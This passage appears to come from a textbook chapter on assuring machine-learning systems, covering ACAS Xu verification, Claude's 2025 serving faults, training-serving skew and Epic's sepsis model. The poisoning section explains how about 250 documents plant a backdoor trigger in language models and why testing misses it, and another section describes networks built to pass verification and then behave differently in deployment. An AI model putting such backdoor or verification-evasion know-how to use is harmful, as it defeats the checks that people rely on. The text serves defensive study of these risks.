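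Collision-avoidance networks suit formal verification (mathematical proof) much better than pedestrian detectors do. Each network in the version researchers usually verify has only 300 neurons and roughly 13,000 parameters. Engineers can describe a range of encounters in feet and radians, but nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a child. The table also provides a reference answer for every situation on its grid, so nobody has to label those situations.

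### Proof by a failed search

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that proves a property of a network by searching for a counterexample. To prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in some range of encounters, the program searches for an encounter in that range where the network gives that advice. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds for the whole range.

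The method relies on a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once it is known which neurons are active, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard technique of linear optimisation, can solve.

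Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network of two neurons, P and Q. P receives the input x and Q receives −x, so P outputs max(0, x) and Q outputs max(0, −x). The network's output y is the sum of their outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The program searches this range for an x that makes y at least 1.5.

It can first work out bounds. P's output is between 0 and 1, and so is Q's, which puts y between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the matter, because 1.5 is below 2. The program then splits the problem by the state of P:

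- If P is active, x is at least 0. Q receives zero or a negative number and outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If P is inactive, x is at most 0. P outputs 0 and Q outputs −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

y cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the property is proved for infinitely many values of x. The first bound was too loose because it treated P and Q as if they could both output 1 at once.

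A search can also succeed without splitting. In Katz and colleagues' own example, x must be between 0 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. Since y is too small, it raises both y and P's output to 0.5. P's output no longer matches its input, so the program raises that input to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5. Q then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. The values now meet every constraint, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

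A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by repairing values as above, and by tightening bounds until many neurons can have only one state. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined the states of the rest. But Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

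### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
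| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 1 each | Both proved |
| Intruder nearby after a "weak right" advisory: "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
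| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. That may be right, but a regulator would want the requirement settled before the test. The last failure was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They would then have to repeat any proof about the old network on the new one. Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

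A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. The property for the approaching intruder covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. They close that distance in less than a second, so if they are at the same altitude, even a strong turn comes far too late. The proof is a useful check for gross errors, but it doesn't show that the network advises a turn in time.

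Reluplex can also prove that small input changes leave the advisory unchanged, which is close to what EASA asks for in objective LM-12. Katz and colleagues did this around five chosen points. They could prove a version that covers all inputs only for small networks.

### Checking every entry in the table

Verification has since become a research field with its own annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. The ACAS Xu networks remain a common benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them to calculate bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. These bounds are more informative than a result of "false", but unlike a proof for all inputs, they depend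 on how often each kind of encounter occurs.

Size is still a problem. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which no tool could both handle large problems and always reach an answer (completeness). Their software instead runs the network on every entry of the reference table and stores the entries that the network gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. This combination, called a Safety Net, agrees with the original table at every point of the grid.

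With the best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the original table's entries. A badly trained network would need a larger correction table, so good training saves memory, but evidence about the training is almost irrelevant to whether the system reproduces the original table.

Christensen and colleagues tested their guarantee only on simplified, open-source versions of the tables, and the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger. The guarantee also covers only the grid points, so an aircraft at an intermediate distance might receive an unchecked answer. Rounding each measurement to the nearest grid point before the lookup would close this gap. Finally, if the table's designers wrongly assumed that intruders never turn sharply, a perfect copy of the table contains the same mistake, so engineers also need evidence about how the table was made.

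### The network and the aircraft in flight

The properties in *Reluplex* each concern a single output, but a collision depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves after each one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this whole loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

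Bak and Tran's method works backwards from a collision. It starts with a group of states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and calculates where they could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led from there to the collision. If so, it goes back another second. The collision is possible if a trail leads back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, and impossible if every trail ends before that. To keep the number of network runs finite, the method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Bak and Tran then replayed the collisions they found, using the original networks without rounding.

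They usually found a collision within a minute. In one collision, the ownship is already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If they are right, the fault was present before training began, in how developers represented the angle.

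Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. Random testing would probably have missed it, since they found only about seven collisions in 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, all with the ownship below 350 feet per second.

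Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table, so their study does not show that the neural networks are worse than the table. Some of the collisions might also occur with the table. The cause of a collision hardly matters to an aircraft operator, but it affects the repair. A collision caused by compression calls for different training, while one caused by the system's limited range may require a design change.

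The assumptions about the aircraft belong in the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a domain for PYCASX, a similar system built at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). An earlier domain for ACAS Xu had only six attributes: the distance, angles, speeds and time to loss of separation. The new one also requires, for example, that the ownship be able to turn at 3 degrees a second. Without that condition, a network could give a correct advisory that the aircraft cannot follow.

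The new domain also assumes that the pilot reacts instantly and that GPS has no error. At 600 knots, the highest speed the domain allows, an aircraft travels about 5,000 feet in five seconds. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, a collision analysis that assumes no delay does not apply, even though every proof about the network is still correct. Werner and colleagues left the distributions of most attributes blank, to be filled in once developers have collected data, so the domain cannot yet support a claim about an error rate.

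### When the computer rounds differently

Proof tools usually analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, numbers around 100 million are eight apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it first and then adding 1 gives 1.

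Rounding can affect the proof tool as well as the network. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed and corrects the accumulated error when it becomes too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a trained network.

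In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks. An ordinary ACAS Xu network is unlikely to behave like this by accident, and rounding should matter mostly where two advisories have nearly equal scores. But a dishonest supplier could deliver a network that passes verification and then acts differently on the aircraft, so it can matter who produced the parameters even when there is a proof.

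Analysing the actual program would be better than analysing an idealised network. However, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), common file formats for networks leave out most of the details this requires, and software verifiers handle large networks poorly. EASA's conversion objectives partly address this gap by requiring checks on the inference model. If a system has rounded inputs and few enough of them are permitted, engineers can avoid the problem altogether by running every permitted input on the type of computer used in the aircraft.

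### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Large language models have none of ACAS Xu's advantages. Their input can be almost any text, there is no table of correct answers, and the largest model in the following experiment has about a million times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network. Their developers also collect much of the training text from public websites, where strangers can add to it.

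Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested what such a stranger could achieve by poisoning training data, which means inserting harmful examples into it. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and added different numbers of poisoned documents.

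About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 generally were not. According to the summary of the experiment in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. They make up about 0.007% of the smallest. If an attacker needed to poison a constant percentage of the training set, the largest model would have required almost 11,000 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model.

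The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, this does not prove that 250 documents could teach a model something more complex, such as leaking private data, or that 250 would be enough for the much larger models now in use. The experiment does undermine the idea that a huge training set dilutes an attack until it is harmless. Access to the data may also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images for about $60.

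Other kinds of poisoning may behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one name over another by inserting posts into public discussions. At the highest dose, 0.1% of the tokens, the smallest model's preference for the favoured name rose from 55% to 74%. Instruction fine-tuning then removed more than half of the effect, and over 85% in the largest models. Developers could find such a general preference by asking the model about both names. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

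Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences. A million test prompts with 500 different sequences each would cover at most 0.0004% of them, and an attacker would choose one that hardly ever occurs in normal text. The model could therefore pass every test. A statistical bound on its error rate would be correct, but it would not protect against someone who knows the trigger and uses it.

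Formal verification does not currently solve this problem. An engineer would first have to define unacceptable output mathematically, which is hard for "no gibberish" and much harder for "no harmful advice". The engineer would then have to prove that no possible prompt produces such output, but the model is far beyond what complete proof tools can handle.

### When evidence about the data is indispensable

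Suppose a saboteur alters the training data of an ACAS Xu network so that it advises turning towards the intruder at one particular distance. If the aircraft rounds its inputs to a grid, and engineers have checked every grid point on the type of computer the aircraft uses, they will find the wrong advisory and can store the right one in the correction table, even if they never learn that anyone tampered with the data. For the claim that the system reproduces the original lookup table, a sufficient check of the frozen model replaces evidence about its training.

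This works only because the check covers every input the program can receive, uses the program's real arithmetic, and compares the results with a complete set of answers that the saboteur could not change. For a pedestrian detector or a language model, the check cannot cover every input, and no such set of answers exists. The developers therefore need evidence about the data as well. If nobody outside the project could influence the data, this evidence may mainly concern data quality, as in SMIRK's safety case. If outsiders could, the developers also need evidence of provenance, which must show where each part of the data came from, who could change it, and whether the files used in training are the ones the developers approved.

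Provenance records cannot prove that the data are clean. Souly and colleagues' largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones, far too many for people to read. A record that a document came from a public forum does not show what its author intended. But developers can use the records to exclude sources that anyone can edit, or to limit how much they take from each. If someone later discovers a trigger, developers can trace the documents that contain it, remove everything from the same source and train a new model on the remaining data.

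## Claude in 2025: faults in the serving software around a trained model

The software that runs a model for its users can make the model's answers worse, even if the training data are clean and the model has passed its tests. In August and early September 2025, three faults in such software degraded some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the causes, the dates and the shares of requests affected.

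The models' parameters almost certainly stayed the same, although Anthropic does not say so explicitly and nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic blames "infrastructure bugs alone", and its fixes changed routing rules, server settings and sampling code, not the models. In its documentation at the time, it also promised that models with the same snapshot date (part of the model's name) were identical on all platforms and did not change.

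### From a request to an answer

A router first assigns each request to a server. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and runs it on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Servers with the same chip can have different settings, for instance to handle very long inputs.

On the server, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program called the sampler discards unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, picks one of the rest at random according to their probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or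 0.999.

Suppose the text so far is "The dose is 5", and the network gives "mg" a probability of 90%, "ml" 6%, "g" 3% and everything else a combined 1%. With a threshold of 0.99, the sampler chooses among "mg", "ml" and "g". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the sampler should always pick "mg".

A compiler must first translate the developers' program into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, it may rearrange calculations or change the number of bits they use. Claude's models are also too large for one chip, so dozens of chips must exchange data even to sort the probabilities. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised program. In the earlier notation, one trained model f has several inference models g, and Anthropic aims for the same quality from all of them.

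### Requests on the wrong servers

On 5 August, the router began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the router spreads work across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

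Users whose requests went to these servers got worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long inputs handled short ones badly. It corrected the routing rules on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. The share of misrouted requests was much lower on the other companies' services, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

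### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers might receive code with obvious syntax errors.

The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic went back to the earlier configuration. In its first notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours. It also reported problems with tool calling, in which the model instructs another program to do something. A stray token in such an instruction could change what that program does.

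### A compiler fault behind a workaround

The third fault began with the repair of an earlier bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the sampler on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The models calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones.

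As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012. Neighbouring numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart in the 16-bit format, which rounds 0.4012 to 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability using 32 bits and gets 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4012, so the sampler discards the most probable token.

Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic installed new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another fault that it had accidentally hidden. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method of finding the top k tokens. The method should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. In the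 dose example, if the method misses "mg", the sampler picks "ml" from the remaining tokens about six times in ten, even though the network's probabilities are correct.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether it appeared could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found matching user reports for Opus 3. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there too. It then switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of speed.

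All three faults reduced the quality of a chatbot's answers. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation. The company reports no injuries and did not publish how many answers were wrong, so the case shows a mechanism but does not measure a safety harm. The same mechanism could operate in a system that drafts prescriptions, where writing "ml" instead of "mg" might contribute to a hazard if nobody checked the draft.

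### How many users meet a rare fault

A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. If it affects each request independently with probability p, the chance that a user encounters it at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 50, this is about 39%.

However, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so requests were not routed independently. After one request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The table compares three ways of assigning 50 requests per user when 1% of all requests go wrong.

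| Assignment to servers | Users who meet the fault | Bad requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 39% | 1.3 |
| Five conversations of ten requests, each kept on one server | 4.9% | 10 |
| All 50 requests on one server | 1% | 50 |

Sticky routing concentrates the same number of bad requests on fewer people. This helps explain why some users complained persistently in August while others noticed nothing. It also makes asking again in the same conversation a weaker check on a doubtful answer, because if a faulty server gave the first answer, it will probably give the second. For a safety function, a run of errors can be much worse than the same number of scattered ones, as with the robot arm's missed detections.

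About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request were misrouted independently, a user would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 44 requests at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, or after two at the peak rate of 16%.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

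Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and try the new version on a small "canary" group first. These checks did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct it and still pass the benchmark.

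Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. On a hypothetical 500-question benchmark where the model normally answers 80% correctly, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, but a fault that ruins 0.8% of the answers lowers the score by only about 0.6 points. Detecting that drop at two standard errors would take more than 30,000 questions in each of the two runs being compared. If sticky routing keeps the whole benchmark on one unaffected server, adding questions will not reveal a fault on another.

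Privacy rules made the investigation harder by restricting when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change to routing made that day.

User reports eventually led Anthropic to the faults. The first reports, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent enough that the company opened an investigation. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two separate bugs, and it thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the bugs also affected Opus 3.

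Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers. This measure is the most relevant to the routing fault, because a test on a correctly chosen server could not detect it.

### Training–serving skew

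Errors can also enter before the network starts calculating. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* defines training–serving skew as any difference between a model's performance in training and in use. One cause is that the training and serving pipelines handle data differently, so the model receives different numbers for the same situation.

Suppose a model estimates a lorry's stopping distance in metres from its speed v in kilometres per hour, using the learned rule 0.006v² + 0.28v. At 80 km/h, the answer is about 61 metres. But the lorry's software supplies the speed in miles per hour, so the model receives 50 and returns 29 metres, less than half the correct distance. The model's parameters are right, and a check for implausible values would not flag the input, because 50 is an ordinary speed.

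Mistakes like this are easy to make because training and use often need separate programs. In *The ML Test Score*, Breck, Cai and colleagues explain that training code is usually flexible so that developers can experiment, while the code in the product has to be fast. They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that skew between the two had caused problems for many of them. Yet the test for skew was among those teams ran least often, and the paper calls it perhaps the "most important and least implemented test".

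In this test, the product records a sample of the inputs that the model received, and developers run the same raw data through the training pipeline. The pipeline should produce values identical to the recorded inputs. Google also recommends using the recorded inputs for later training and sharing code between the training and serving pipelines. YouTube's home page team switched to recorded inputs and reported significantly better quality with simpler code.

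The lorry's error would appear in the distribution-shift bracket of the earlier identity, although nothing about lorries or roads has changed. Collecting more recordings in kilometres per hour and retraining would not help. The next chapter covers cases where the people or conditions being measured do change.

### Diagnosis by substituting one layer at a time

To find where an error enters, developers can save the inputs that led to bad answers and run them through the trained model in the training software. If the answers are still bad, the likely causes are the data, the training process or the requirements. If they are good, the developers can return to the served system and replace one layer at a time until its answers match those from the training software.

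| Layer replaced | What the developers compare | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The usual route with a direct connection to the intended server | Short requests on long-input servers |
| Input preparation | Recorded model inputs with those from the training pipeline | Miles in place of kilometres |
| Server configuration | Token probabilities under the new and the previous settings | Thai tokens in an English answer |
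| Sampler | Approximate and exact search on the same probabilities | A missing top token |
| Compiler and chip | The same code on another kind of processor | Incorrect compilation for TPUs |

In the lorry, the served system gives 29 metres and the trained model gives 61. If an engineer enters a speed of 80 directly into the inference model and gets 61, the compiled model and the chip have handled this input correctly, so the error must be in how the system prepares the speed.

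Comparing runs of a language model takes more care because two correct runs can produce different text. Developers can compare the probabilities before sampling, within a tolerance for rounding, and then test the sampler separately with fixed probabilities and the same random numbers. Anthropic's engineers used substitution for the compiler bug, writing a short program that reproduced the faulty search on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

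OpenAI investigated more broadly that October, after complaints about its programming assistant Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team evaluated each type of hardware, successive versions of the program and two months of changes to the model's instructions. They removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. They also compared the tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra newline characters, which were harmless.

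The investigators found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format, but they found no single large cause. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and sometimes made Codex switch languages mid-answer. Claude had shown almost the same symptom for a different reason, so the symptom alone does not identify the faulty layer.

Substitution works best when there is one fault and it appears reliably. The December workaround for one bug hid another, so even a correct replacement for a layer can make matters worse by exposing a hidden bug. A bug that depends on batch size may also disappear when an engineer replays a request alone, so the developers need to reproduce the original load as well as the input.

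### Version control beyond the parameters

A customer who chooses a particular version of Claude fixes the model's parameters but not all of the software that serves it. Anthropic says in *Model IDs and versioning* that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change under the same model name, and that such changes occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. A safety case that gives only the model name would therefore not identify the system that engineers tested.

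Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a configuration that comprises the code, data, feature definitions, parameters, prompts and execution environment. Behaviour depends on the whole configuration, so anyone who wants to reproduce it has to fix every part. For a deployed model, the Claude faults and the skew example suggest keeping these items under version control besides the parameters:

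- the code that prepares inputs, including units and the division of text into tokens
- the compiler version and settings, such as the XLA option that permits extra precision
- the number formats, the sampling code and its settings
- the configuration of each type of server, and the rules that assign requests to servers
- every workaround, with the reason for it and a test that fails without it.

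A later episode shows that a product's own settings can also cause faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from March and April 2026 that made Claude Code worse while the underlying service was unaffected. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. A caching bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. Anthropic also added an instruction to keep the model's text short to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends with each request. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem with this addition, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

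Version control also has to record which configuration produced each answer. During a gradual release, two users may receive answers from different versions at the same time, so a list of approved versions does not show which one a complaint concerns. OpenAI's team could trace reported Codex conversations to the exact hardware that processed them, which made comparisons between hardware types much more useful.

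Some conditions can't be fixed in advance, such as the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Aviation's checks on one target computer also have no simple equivalent in a cloud service that moves requests between thousands of chips. A safety case can state the permitted range for such conditions, include tests across it, and require the system to record the values in use. If the tests cover batches of up to 32 requests, the server should not be able to form a batch of 64.

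## A hospital sepsis model: fixed parameters and changing patients

A hospital can leave a model's parameters and the surrounding software unchanged and still get worse predictions, because its patients change. An example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, an American company, includes in patient-record software that many hospitals use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

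Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score from each patient's record, and clinicians receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital set. The hazard is that a patient with sepsis goes untreated for too long. False alerts contribute to this hazard indirectly, because staff who receive too many may stop reacting to them.

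### The 2021 validation

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays).

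Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

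With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It found 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so the alerts could have helped at most 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a statement in which Epic replied that its customers could find accuracy measurements and information about the model's training on its UserWeb site. That helps hospitals that have bought the model, but not outside researchers. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

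### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust its parameters using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, so the 2021 results are still relevant.

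Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated version 2 at four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own patients. Version 1 ran silently for comparison. Across 227,091 encounters, version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

Better scores do not establish that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's model that suggested better outcomes. It compared a hospital before and after it introduced alerts, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. However, the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff may have been recording milder cases as sepsis in the later period, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

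### The choice of label

No single test establishes sepsis, so developers have to decide which records count as cases and when each case began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases for version 1 from billing codes and dated the onset from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably be mislabelled. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

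This cause belongs to the training data pipeline, like the annotators' rule about half-hidden workers in the robot arm example. Dutta and colleagues provide good evidence that the label matters. They trained version 2 on local data and ran it silently for 24 weeks in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then scored the same predictions against three definitions:

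| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The parameters, patients and scores are the same in all three rows, so only the definition can explain the differences. Whether billing codes caused the weak results of version 1 is less certain. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the fitting to each hospital at the same time, so the improvement in version 2 doesn't show how much the label contributed.

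The new label still depends on what clinicians do. As Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, Sepsis-3 requires an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics. If clinicians overlook a patient's sepsis, the patient is labelled as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

### Inputs that contain a clinician's suspicion

The STPA of the Dutch hospital's sepsis model identified the risk that a model might learn from tests a physician had ordered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that looked for this effect in Epic's model, using the records of 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

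Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and clinicians often place these orders because they already suspect an infection. The fault is in variable selection, which is also part of the training data pipeline. An ordinary test will not reveal it, because the test records contain the orders too.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.53 is strong evidence that the usual score exaggerated the model's value as an early warning. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because excluding later predictions also excludes the hours in which blood pressure and breathing get worse, so even a model that used only vital signs would lose accuracy. A better test of the cause would compare models with and without the suspect inputs at the same hour.

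Version 2 seems to depend less on these inputs, although it still uses medicines given to the patient. At the four health systems, its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Average precision, a measure based on the share of alerts that are correct, rose in the same analysis, so the result is hard to interpret.

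### Alert thresholds

Like SMIRK's confidence threshold, the alert threshold is a setting in the deployed system that a hospital can change without changing the model's parameters. At Mass General Brigham, the model with a threshold of 9 identified 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

The threshold affects the number of alerts, but it cannot explain version 1's AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC covers all possible thresholds. A hospital that raised the threshold would have had fewer false alerts, but its share of missed cases would have risen above 67%.

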